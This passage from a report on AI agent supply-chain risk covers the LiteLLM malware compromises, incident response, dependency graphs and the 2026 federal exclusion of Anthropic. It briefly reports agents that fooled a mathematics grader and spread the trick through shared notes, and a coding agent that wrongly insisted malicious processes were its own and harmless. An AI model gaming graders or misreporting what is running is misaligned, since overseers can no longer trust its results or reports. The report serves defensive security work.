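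In a similar case, nobody planted the cheat. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 open mathematics problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library of notes, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the other 34.

An ordinary dependency graph could miss these routes, because an agent may read another's notes without needing them to do its job. The shop should add a separate kind of arrow for "can pass text to" and repeat the reachability search with it. In the refund assistant, these arrows would run from the fraud-check agent to the planner and from the planner to the checker. If the checker sees the planner's reasoning before forming its own view, it may repeat the planner's mistake. The shop could show the checker only the claim and the refund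 rules, then compare its answer with the planner's.

The checker can also pick up the planner's errors more slowly, through its training data. When the shop trains the next version of the checker on recent refund decisions, many of those decisions will be the planner's. If staff missed any wrong approvals, the checker will learn to approve similar claims. The dataset's provenance entry would reveal this loop if it recorded who made each decision.

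### What an arrow doesn't measure

Two arrows to the same component in a dependency graph can represent very different risks. Two Cloudflare products for publishing websites, Pages and Workers Assets, both keep their files in Workers KV, so a graph would show the same arrow for each. During the June 2025 outage, the error rate for Pages peaked at nearly 100%, while Workers Assets had errors on an average of only about 0.06% more requests than usual.

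The effect also depends on what a system does when a component is missing. Cloudflare's login product refuses access if it can't retrieve the customer's rules, so it turned away every login that depended on a user's identity. Engineers switched off certain checks in Cloudflare's bot-detection product to avoid blocking visitors, so someone could have reused an old pass. If the fraud check goes down, the shop must likewise choose between stopping refunds and paying them unchecked, and it should record that choice next to the arrow in the graph.

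A dependency graph also cannot establish that a fallback works. When Cloudflare lost its storage provider, the obvious remedy was to return to the provider it had dropped a few months earlier. Robinson and Trautmann report that Cloudflare could not do this quickly because the infrastructure was gone and the code had decayed. An out-of-date record could easily have listed that provider as a fallback.

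### Testing by breaking things on purpose

The shop can test a fallback by causing a failure itself. One quiet evening, it could block calls to provider A for an hour and see whether the checker's model takes over. The test might reveal that the planner's prompt doesn't suit the other model, or that the hosting company's machine is too slow for twice the traffic. It would also show whether the assistant detects that it has lost its second opinion, since the same model would be both planning and checking.

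Such a test could still give a false sense of security. Blocking the shop's calls to provider A doesn't block the vendor's, so the fraud-check agent would keep working and refunds would continue, whereas in a real outage they would stop. The merged graph shows this problem immediately, but the test can reveal it only if the vendor takes part.

| Possible problem | Graph analysis | Blocking provider A for an hour |
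|---|---|---|
| Both models use one gateway | Finds it | Misses it, because the gateway keeps working |
| The fraud check needs provider A | Finds it if the vendor discloses it | Misses it unless the vendor joins in |
| The spare model can't handle the traffic | Misses it | Finds it if the test is busy enough |
| Both models approve the same false claims | May suggest it, if they share a parent | Misses it |

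The last problem needs a different test, which doesn't interrupt anything. The shop can run both models on 1,000 old claims that staff decided carefully and that were not in the checker's training data, then count the claims that both get wrong. If each model errs 10% of the time, independent errors would produce about 10 shared errors, while a correlation of 0.5 would produce about 55. A sample of 1,000 claims is large enough to show that difference clearly. The old claims won't include next year's fraud, though, so the shop should add new kinds of false claim as staff discover them.

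Graph analysis is the easier place to start, because it covers every recorded component at once and can't break anything. It can also suggest which failures to cause deliberately in tests. Those tests can uncover faults that nobody thought to record. When Cloudflare moved Workers KV back to two storage systems, it started with its own internal services and compared the answers from both. It found that a customer who saved a value and immediately read it could now get the old one. Cloudflare briefly reversed part of the change and wrote a test that rapidly mixed reads and writes to provoke the fault.

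Both methods have to be repeated, because a new vendor or gateway version changes the graph, and a fallback that worked months ago may no longer work if nobody has used it since.

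## Responding when a component is compromised

An attacker who takes over the refund assistant's gateway library may prefer to keep it running, because it holds the keys to both model providers. The shop then has to find every copy of the library and replace every key those copies could reach, ideally before the attacker uses them.

### The steps of a response

Suppose the gateway library is LiteLLM, and the shop learns one morning that somebody has published a malicious version of it. The response has seven steps:

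1. **Receive the advisory.** The shop follows public vulnerability databases and its suppliers' security notices.
2. **Match the identifiers.** A program looks for the package name and the bad versions in the shop's bills of materials.
3. **Find the affected systems.** Staff trace each match to actual servers, build machines and laptops.
4. **Decide whether the flaw can be exploited there.** This depends on how each system uses the component.
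5. **Contain it.** Staff disconnect the affected systems or block the component.
6. **Rotate credentials.** Staff cancel every key the affected systems could reach and issue new ones.
7. **Notify customers.** The shop tells anyone whose data or systems may be at risk.

With an ordinary flaw, the shop can often take some time over the fourth step. For example, LiteLLM had a critical login flaw in early 2026 that affected only deployments with one optional login method switched on. An SBOM would show that the shop had the vulnerable version, but staff would have to check the settings to see whether that method was on.

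When a release is malicious, containment should come before investigation because the attacker's code is already inside the system. The investigation should then focus on whether the code ran and what it could reach. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) advises separating systems where the package was only present from those where it probably ran, and advises against treating any system as safe without proof.

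Stolen keys keep working until somebody cancels them, so removing the bad version isn't enough. The nine-field inventory entries help because they record which key each tool uses and what that key allows. But a malicious package can also steal keys unrelated to its own work, so the shop needs a list of everything stored on each machine. If a stolen key could publish software, staff should also check whatever the company has released since the theft.

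### VEX statements

A supplier usually knows better than its customers whether a flaw matters in its product. A VEX statement (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) passes this knowledge on in machine-readable form. It names a product and a flaw, and gives one of four statuses:

- not affected, with a reason
- affected, with advice on what to do
- fixed
- under investigation

CISA lists five reasons a product may be "not affected" by a vulnerability. The component may be missing from the product, or the product may include it without the vulnerable code. The code may be present but never run, attackers may be unable to control it, or another protection may already block the attack.

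LiteLLM published a plain-language equivalent of a VEX statement in May 2026, after attackers released a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, so its users had reason to worry. LiteLLM explained that it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. A VEX statement would give LiteLLM's status as "not affected" because the component is not present.

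VEX also suits suppliers that keep their components secret, such as the fraud-check vendor. But a vendor that doesn't know its own dependencies could unknowingly give the wrong status.

The "fixed" status can mislead after a malicious release. If the vendor installed the bad version in the morning and a clean one in the afternoon, its current product is fixed, but the bad version may already have stolen its keys. The shop should ask whether the vendor ever ran the bad version. The vendor can answer only if it keeps its old records.

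### What vulnerability databases lack

Databases such as CVE and OSV mainly describe flaws in software products and packages. This works for many parts of an agent system. For instance, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that a login flaw in LiteLLM's MCP endpoint has a CVE number. The March compromise had an entry, PYSEC-2026-2, in the Python advisory database, but the security company Corgea (2026) lists no CVE number for it. A scanner that read only CVE entries could have missed both this compromise and the malicious Postmark tool server.

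The databases are much less suited to the parts that aren't packages.

| Component | What a scanner could match | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway library or local tool server | Package name and version | Usually nothing |
| Remote tool server | Address | The dates when it was unsafe, since its operator can change it for everybody at once |
| Open-weight model | Hash of the weights | An agreed way to search for models derived from it |
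| Hosted model | Provider and model name | A dependable version, because the provider can change the model without renaming it |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | A public entry, because most prompts are private |

It is also hard to decide what counts as a flaw in a model. A vulnerable library usually has a specific mistake that its developers can correct. A model, however, might approve a certain kind of false claim 30% of the time, and retraining might reduce this to 5%. A vulnerability database would have to publish the test and both rates before a customer could decide whether the new version was good enough to call fixed.

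An entry about developer B's original model could still help the shop. The checker's hash wouldn't match the one in that entry, but a scanner could follow the checker's "derived from" link to the parent model's hash and flag the checker for testing.

### How the Trivy breach reached LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner and SBOM generator. On March 19, according to Datadog Security Labs, attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on an add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds. A tag is a label that its owner can move to different code, so a project that referenced an old version by its tag could receive the attackers' code.

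LiteLLM used Trivy, a security scanner, in its release pipeline, which automatically tests, builds and publishes its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say this was dangerous because the pipeline didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They believe the attackers got those credentials when the malicious scanner ran during a security check.

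On March 24 the attackers used a stolen token to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process, so neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM publishes its source code. Both versions stole credentials from the machines they ran on.

| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
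| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A laptop at the AI company FutureSearch downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:13 | The laptop's owner starts investigating |
| 11:40 | The owner finds malware in the LiteLLM package |
| 11:58 | The owner confirms that PyPI still offers the bad version, and emails PyPI |
| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, by its own account |

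The engineer who found the malware hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the Cursor code editor had automatically started a local tool server that FutureSearch had mostly stopped using. The server required LiteLLM without specifying a version, so the program that launched it downloaded the newest one.

The discovery also involved some luck, because the engineer would have had little reason to look if a mistake in the malware had not made the laptop freeze. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which helped with the search. Claude at first insisted that the strange processes were its own and harmless, and the engineer had to keep asking.

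### How long the bad versions were available

Two accounts of the exposure differ widely. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload, and counts 46,996 downloads of the two versions in that time. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives an exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's account of the quarantine time is probably right. FutureSearch's own transcript shows the engineer downloading the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, 33 minutes after the supposed quarantine. PyPI reports that the first warning came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counting from the upload of version 1.82.7. The quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later.

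The longer period also explains the difference in downloads fairly well. FutureSearch's count averages about 1,020 downloads a minute. If PyPI counted the same kind of downloads, the other 72,000 or so came over the next 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute. The rate may have fallen because people saw the warnings, but neither account gives a reason.

A company that checked only build logs from before 11:25 would have missed the period when about 60% of the downloads in PyPI's count occurred. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also gives the shorter exposure, about 40 minutes, but warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 may be affected. The same page includes two scripts that search company build logs for the compromised versions. As published, both search only up to 12:44, about 27 minutes before the quarantine.

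Neither figure is a count of victims, because one build server can download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 was harmless unless a program used a particular part of LiteLLM.

### How many packages and organisations were exposed

FutureSearch also looked up every PyPI package that directly depends on LiteLLM. Of these 2,337 packages, 2,054 (88%) had version rules that allowed a malicious release.

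| Version rule | Packages | Allowed a bad version? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum above the bad versions | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum below the bad versions | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | 209 | No |

The 88% describes what the rules allowed, not the share of users who installed malware. Anyone who already had an older version of LiteLLM and didn't update was safe. But the analysis leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, so more packages could have brought in the malware than it counted.

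Many of these loose rules were reasonable. A library's author wants it to work alongside other libraries, which is difficult if each one requires a different exact version of LiteLLM. The developers of a finished application are in a better position to pin every dependency to an exact version.

In August 2026, security companies published much larger numbers. Ofonagoro (2026) titled an article *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, but wrote more cautiously in its summary that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. According to Corgea, researchers had reconstructed a set of about 434,000 build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets were potentially exposed. A separate count of the same material came to 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations.

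These numbers cover the wider campaign from March 19 to 24, and another security company thought many of the organisations had probably lost their secrets earlier, through Trivy. The researchers also didn't confirm that anyone had used every secret. An organisation on the list has good reason to replace its keys and investigate, but being listed doesn't show that it installed LiteLLM.

### What a bill of materials would have changed

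A bill of materials would not have prevented the theft. If the shop had updated LiteLLM at 11:00 and then generated a new SBOM, the SBOM would have correctly listed version 1.82.8, but the malware could already have taken the keys.

Many companies ran LiteLLM only because an agent framework or a tool server depended on it. SBOMs that included transitive dependencies could have shortened the search for these copies, because staff could have found them with one query.

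Such a query could have missed the malware on the engineer's laptop. The engineer's own project used LiteLLM 1.70.4, which was safe, and its rules excluded versions as new as the malicious ones. An SBOM of that project would have correctly shown no malicious version, even while the tool server on the same laptop was running the malware. The search therefore has to cover developers' machines and the tools their editors start, as well as the products a company ships.

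Projects that listed LiteLLM without an exact version were the most likely to download its newest release. Syft and Trivy can leave a Python package out of an SBOM when it is listed this way.

An inventory can also be out of date when a component is compromised. Datadog Security Labs suggested that its customers also search for version 1.82.6, which was clean, because a system listed with that version might have updated to a malicious one since the last scan. A company that keeps only its latest SBOM can miss past exposure, because a build that used the malicious version at noon might have been replaced by a clean one by evening.

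Dependency tracking could have helped most further upstream. The attackers compromised Trivy five days before they published the malicious version of LiteLLM. Anyone who knew during those five days that LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy could have asked the maintainers to replace their publishing credentials.

An ordinary SBOM for LiteLLM wouldn't have shown this connection, because Trivy only inspected the software during the build and was neither part of LiteLLM nor needed to run it. But Trend Micro points out that security tools in a pipeline have the same access as the tools that release the software. LiteLLM could have listed Trivy in the separate CycloneDX section for how a component was made. The entry would have needed to include the version that actually ran, because the pipeline's settings didn't specify one.

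CISA already asks for a field in each SBOM that names the tool that generated it, and Trivy is a common choice. A company with SBOMs from fifty suppliers could have searched that field on March 20 and written to every supplier that used Trivy. This might have given customers a partial warning without a new standard, but it would have missed suppliers that used Trivy only for scanning.

### Evidence from earlier incidents

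The usual example of a slow search is the response to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j was hidden inside many other products. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

That figure shows that responding without good records can be very expensive, but it doesn't show how much an SBOM would have saved, because the department also had to install updates and look for intruders. That work would have taken time even with a perfect list of components.

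There still seem to be no good measurements of whether SBOM users respond faster. Comparing companies with and without SBOMs wouldn't settle the question, because a company that keeps careful records probably also installs updates quickly. A more convincing study would give similar teams the same simulated advisory, let only some use SBOMs, and measure how long each team took to find the affected systems. It would also have to count the systems each team missed, since a team with an incomplete SBOM could finish quickly but overlook some of them.

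Bills of materials could plausibly speed up finding which systems contain a compromised component, since a query can replace days of searching. It is still largely unproven that they speed up the response as a whole, which includes work a query can't do, such as replacing keys.

### Pinning versions and delaying updates

Pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a component, prevented some infections in March. According to LiteLLM, customers who ran its official container image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies. For a whole project, PyPI recommends a lock file that also contains the hash of every package, so the installer rejects a changed file.

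Many users hadn't done this. PyPI compared downloads of the malicious versions with the package's normal traffic of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40 to 50% of installs took the newest version. The estimate is rough because PyPI assumed that installs were spread evenly through the week.

A pin is reliable only if its identifier always refers to the same code. Projects that had pinned Trivy's add-on by tag were still exposed because the attackers moved the tags. Pinning by hash would have protected them.

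Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a newer safe release. It later disclosed a database flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A team that pinned 1.82.6 and never updated it would have avoided the malware but kept the flaw. An SBOM connected to a scanner can alert the team when the pinned version is no longer safe.

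Another defence is what PyPI calls a "dependency cooldown", which stops an installer from using any package version released in, say, the last three days. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined in under three hours. The same campaign reached Telnyx, a telephone-services package, on March 27, and a cooldown would also have kept out the two malicious Telnyx versions, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

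Delaying updates works partly because other people install them sooner. FutureSearch, for example, found the malware by being infected with it. If every company delayed, discovery would depend more on researchers who examine new packages, and some attacks might go unnoticed until the delay ended.

| Measure | Effect on the March attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Helps to find infected systems afterwards | Prevents nothing by itself |
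| Pinning by hash | Blocks the new versions | Also keeps old versions with known flaws |
| Three-day delay | Blocks the new versions until PyPI removes them | Also delays urgent fixes |
| Record of build tools | Could give warning five days earlier | Few suppliers would have one to share |

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM isolated the steps of its pipeline, pinned its build tools and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which accepts uploads only from a project's approved release process. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the attack.

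In October 2026, attackers took over LiteLLM's release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff noticed, removed the file containing the key and put the key on a list for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used it to enter an experimental system for AI agents. That system held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's code.

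On October 21, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The official container images were also malicious this time. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them, so customers who had chosen "main-stable" for safety could still have received the malware.

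A record of LiteLLM's agent system that listed its credentials might have helped the company more than it would have helped any customer. An entry showing that an experimental tool held the organisation owner's token would have been alarming even before the attack. But LiteLLM already knew the master key was exposed and didn't cancel it, so a better list wouldn't have fixed that failure.

A three-day delay would have worked again, because the malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours and the container images were gone within three. Pinning an earlier version by hash would also have worked.

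### Less time to respond

Attackers can use stolen keys within hours, as the October attack shows. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports the security company Wiz's findings that users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times and that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

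LiteLLM noticed the malicious release about 80 minutes after the upload. Even if it had warned customers immediately, they would have had only about three hours to find their affected machines and replace their keys. A company with a current inventory could perhaps do this, but one that had to write to its suppliers first almost certainly couldn't.

AI also shortens the time users have to upgrade after an ordinary flaw becomes public. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) warn in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix as a "blueprint" for an attack before users have upgraded. The fix shows which code was wrong, and an agent can work backwards from there. AI helps find new flaws too. Shriki's team at Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code and found a way to take over the machine LiteLLM runs on. The team also found that nearly one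 in ten of about 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the open internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

Defenders have the same tools. With Claude Code's help, the FutureSearch engineer, who had no training in security research, published a warning 49 minutes after starting to investigate. But a fast warning helps other companies only if they can act on it quickly.

Faster attacks make a blanket three-day delay on updates riskier, because attackers may exploit a flaw before the delay ends. PyPI recommends combining delays with a scanner, and two popular update tools already skip the delay for security fixes. The shop can use its bill of materials to check whether an advisory matches a component it has recorded, then install that one fix immediately and keep delaying other updates.

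LiteLLM distributes fixes for its most severe flaws privately before it publishes them. This should protect the organisations that get them early. During that time, everyone else would have no public advisory to check against their SBOMs. If an attacker found the flaw independently, those users could be vulnerable without any way to know.

The shop also depends on how quickly other companies report compromises. If the fraud-check vendor had installed version 1.107.0, the shop's token for the vendor's service might have been among the stolen secrets, and the shop's own record would not have shown it. A three-day reporting deadline in the vendor's contract would have been far too long in October. The shop should ask for notice within hours, and should be able to cancel the token itself without waiting for the vendor to finish its investigation.

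## Responding when a model provider is lost or barred

A company can lose a model provider even when the provider's service is working. The provider may close, retire the model, end the contract or come under a government ban. An outage usually ends within hours, but these losses are permanent, so the company first has to find everywhere it uses the provider's models and then replace them.

### Where a provider's models can be

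| How the model gets in | What a bill of materials shows | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The model, if somebody entered it; a scanner finds only the provider's library | Invoices, network logs |
| Cloud company that resells it | The cloud service, and the model if the entry is specific enough | The cloud bill, the model name in the settings |
| Bought software with a model inside | Nothing, unless the supplier's own record lists the model | A statement from the supplier |
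| Tool that lets each user pick a model | The tool, and perhaps the permitted models | The tool's usage logs |
| Agent that a supplier runs | The agent, often with its model marked as unknown | A statement from the supplier |
| Employees' personal accounts | Nothing | Network logs, expense claims |

Network logs are useful because they include calls that nobody remembered to record. But a call to a resold model goes to the cloud company's address, so the log may not show whose model was used. Calls made by a supplier's software or agent often start on the supplier's machines and never cross the customer's network.

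Merritt Baer, security chief at Enkrypt AI, suggested a more active search to VentureBeat. A company removes the provider's key from a test copy of its systems, waits 48 hours and notes what breaks or gets worse. This should uncover forgotten uses in the company's own software. It would miss a report that runs once a month and, like the shop's test of blocking provider A, wouldn't affect suppliers' own calls to the provider. Baer therefore also recommends asking suppliers which models they use, and doing so before a cutoff, while the customer still has some leverage.

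Few companies seem ready to respond quickly when they lose a model provider. In a January 2026 survey of 200 US security chiefs by Panorays, which sells supplier-risk software, 15% said they could see their whole software supply chain, up from 3% a year earlier. The survey covered software in general, so the share that could trace every model may be lower. In another survey, 49% of 2,000 workers had adopted AI tools without their employer's approval.

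### The 2026 order against Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and contractors had built it into products they sold to the government. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

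The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations, and that a hostile supplier could disable or secretly alter its model. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for AI surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records both positions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

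The government's four measures differed in scope, and the courts treated them differently.

| Measure | What it covered | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Use by all federal agencies | Court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's announcement | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Same court found it unlawful |
| Designation under a military purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Purchases for national security systems | Same court found it unlawful |
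| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | A wider range of Pentagon purchases | Appeals court upheld it |

The district court suspended the first three measures on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The ruling doesn't require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies may still choose another supplier by lawful means.

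The FASCSA designation went to a different court, which refused to suspend it in April and upheld it two to one on September 25. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

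As of late November, the exclusion still applied to Pentagon purchases, while civilian agencies could use Claude. A contractor could lawfully use Claude for a hospital but not on a Pentagon contract. A bill of materials describes a product rather than the contract behind it, so the contractor would also have to record which customers each use of the model serves.

### What contractors had to search for

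The law firm Mayer Brown's guide for contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), sets out the FASCSA duties. A contractor must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied the barred company's products to the government or used them in its government work. If it finds any, it has three business days to report them and ten to report a plan for dealing with them. The same clause binds its subcontractors.

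Three days is a short deadline for a contractor to identify the model, the product and the contract. A current bill of materials would help most here, but the contractor would still need its suppliers' answers before it could say its inquiry was complete.

These duties were narrower than some accounts suggested. The clause Mayer Brown describes requires an inquiry and a report, and it doesn't cover a contractor's unrelated commercial work. The law firm Goodwin likewise concluded that neither law could stop a company from using Claude internally. VentureBeat, however, wrote that any company doing business with the Pentagon had to prove its workflows don't touch Anthropic, and Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) expected the Pentagon to demand certificates of non-use.

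Lawyers disagreed about how quickly to act. Goodwin told contractors to resist immediate changes until they had a written contract modification. Mayer Brown warned a little later that continued use could breach some contracts even without a specific instruction. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested considering whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Some contractors may find that easier than proving they keep two kinds of work apart, but the lawyers' advice isn't evidence of what contractors did.

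Trade associations told the district court that their members also had "no clear guidance" on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. A program written partly with Claude doesn't need Claude to run, and an ordinary bill of materials wouldn't mention Claude. To find such code, a company would need logs from its developers' coding tools, like the ones Uber collects.

### How long the removal took

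Some civilian agencies cut off access within hours. According to the district court's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on February 27, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury finished cutting off access within about a week. They could act quickly because they controlled a menu of models, a subscription or a firewall.

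Finding less visible uses of Claude was a separate task. The health department decided to disable Claude before it knew what the removal would affect. It announced the decision and, on March 2, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The Pentagon took much longer. A March 5 memo gave its departments 180 days, which ran out on September 1. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By October 5, about seven months after the memo, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A Korean account of the BBC's story attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems (정,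 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

Those seven months included choosing, testing and installing other models, so they don't show how long the search took. No agency seems to have published its search time or a list of the uses it missed at first. Michael's 90% is a share of the work the Pentagon knew about, so uses that nobody had found couldn't lower it.

Accounts of how hard the replacement was also conflict. One senior defence official, speaking to Axios, called it an "enormous pain in the ass", according to VentureBeat. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven, a military data platform that had used Claude, so it had a reason to reassure its customer. Both remarks could be true if engineers worked hard and users noticed little.

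New uses can also start during a removal. The district court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around April. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic weeks earlier. An inventory from early March would have missed both deployments, so a company should repeat its search after the deadline.

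### Why replacement takes more than a new key

A new model may format its answers differently, respond more slowly, refuse different requests and make different mistakes. Prompts that worked well with the old model may work less well with the new one, and software that expects the old format may fail. Baer says changing the keys is the easy part and expects more trouble from agent workflows and from code written around one provider's library.

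Even two versions of the same provider's model can behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. A record that listed only "Claude" would not have helped anyone find the cause.

Permissions also need a new review, because the company chose them after seeing how the old model behaved. They can matter as much as the model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

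An ordinary model retirement involves some of the same work. The Pentagon couldn't update a Claude model in place, so each new version replaced the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version with prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The table compares this kind of routine retirement with the loss of a whole provider.

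| | Provider retires one model | Company loses the provider |
|---|---|---|
| What to find | Uses of that model | Uses of all the provider's models |
| Likely successor | The provider's newer model | Another provider's model |
| Contract, keys and library | Mostly stay the same | Change |
| Prompts and tests | Need checking | Need checking, and probably more rewriting |
| Time to compare old and new | Until the retirement date | Until access ends, which may be today |

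How suddenly access ends depends on where the model runs. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so the military could keep using Claude during the phase-out. A company that calls a hosted model has only its contract to protect it from a sudden cutoff.

A record can shorten a replacement if somebody fills it in while the old model still works. For each use of a model, it should hold:

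- the job the model does, and what happens if it stops
- the exact model, its version and the company that supplies it
- the prompts and settings written for that model
- any code that depends on the provider's own formats or library
- a set of test cases with the old model's answers
- the tools and data that the model may use, and which actions need approval
- a fallback, with the date of its last test

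Friedman and Leiserson class the first item as hard to standardise for sharing between companies. That matters less here, because a company can describe the job in its own words for its own staff.

### The refund assistant without provider A

Suppose a new rule gives the shop 30 days to stop using provider A. The shop searches its bill of materials and immediately finds that the planner uses provider A. The bill lists the fraud-check agent's model as withheld and the email tool server's as unknown, so the shop writes to both companies. The email company replies that it uses no model. The fraud-check vendor admits that its agent uses a model from provider A.

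The shop learns from its cloud bill that it uses another of A's models, an embedding model, to search its policy documents. Nobody had recorded this use. The model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that a program can match passages by meaning. Lists from different embedding models aren't comparable, so the shop has to process every document again with the replacement model.

The planner is the most urgent part to replace. The checker's model could take over for a while, but the assistant would lose its second opinion and staff would have to review every refund. The shop uses the 30 days to find a better replacement. While it still has access to A, it runs the planner on its test set of 1,000 old claims and saves each proposal and tool call. It then gives the same claims to two candidate models from other providers.

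Suppose the checker and both candidate planners are each wrong on 100 of the claims, but the first candidate shares about 33 of its errors with the checker and the second shares about 55. The first is the better choice, although the two would score the same if tested without the checker.

Under the shop's old rule, emails needed staff approval only if they promised more than £100. For the first few weeks with the new planner, every email and refund needs staff approval. The shop also cancels its key for provider A, issues a new record, and notes that customers' messages now go to a different company.

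The company can't replace the model inside the vendor's fraud-check agent, so it asks the vendor for a switching date and plans for staff to check claims by hand if the vendor is late. It should also ask which provider the vendor is moving to, because if both companies pick the same one, the planner and the fraud check will again depend on a single provider.

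## Measuring how concentrated model providers are

If thousands of businesses choose the same model provider, its failure could disrupt card payments, insurance claims and hospital bookings on the same day. No business can tell from its own records how many others use the same provider, so regulators should measure this.

A regulator wants to know how many important services would stop or start making the same mistakes if one provider failed, and how hard that provider would be to replace. Market share by revenue is a poor guide to both. One provider might earn billions from students and advertisers whose work can wait a day, while another earns little from supplying the model that forty banks use for fraud checks.

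### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

A single provider with the whole market gives $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and ten providers with equal shares give $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$. Competition authorities usually work with shares of sales. A regulator interested in dependence can use the share of firms that rely on each provider instead.

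Suppose ten firms use AI agents. Four contract with provider A, three with provider B, and the other three each buy from a different software vendor. If the regulator treats each vendor as a separate provider, the index is

$$40^2 + 30^2 + 3 \times 10^2 = 2{,}800$$

The regulator then learns that all three vendors run on A:

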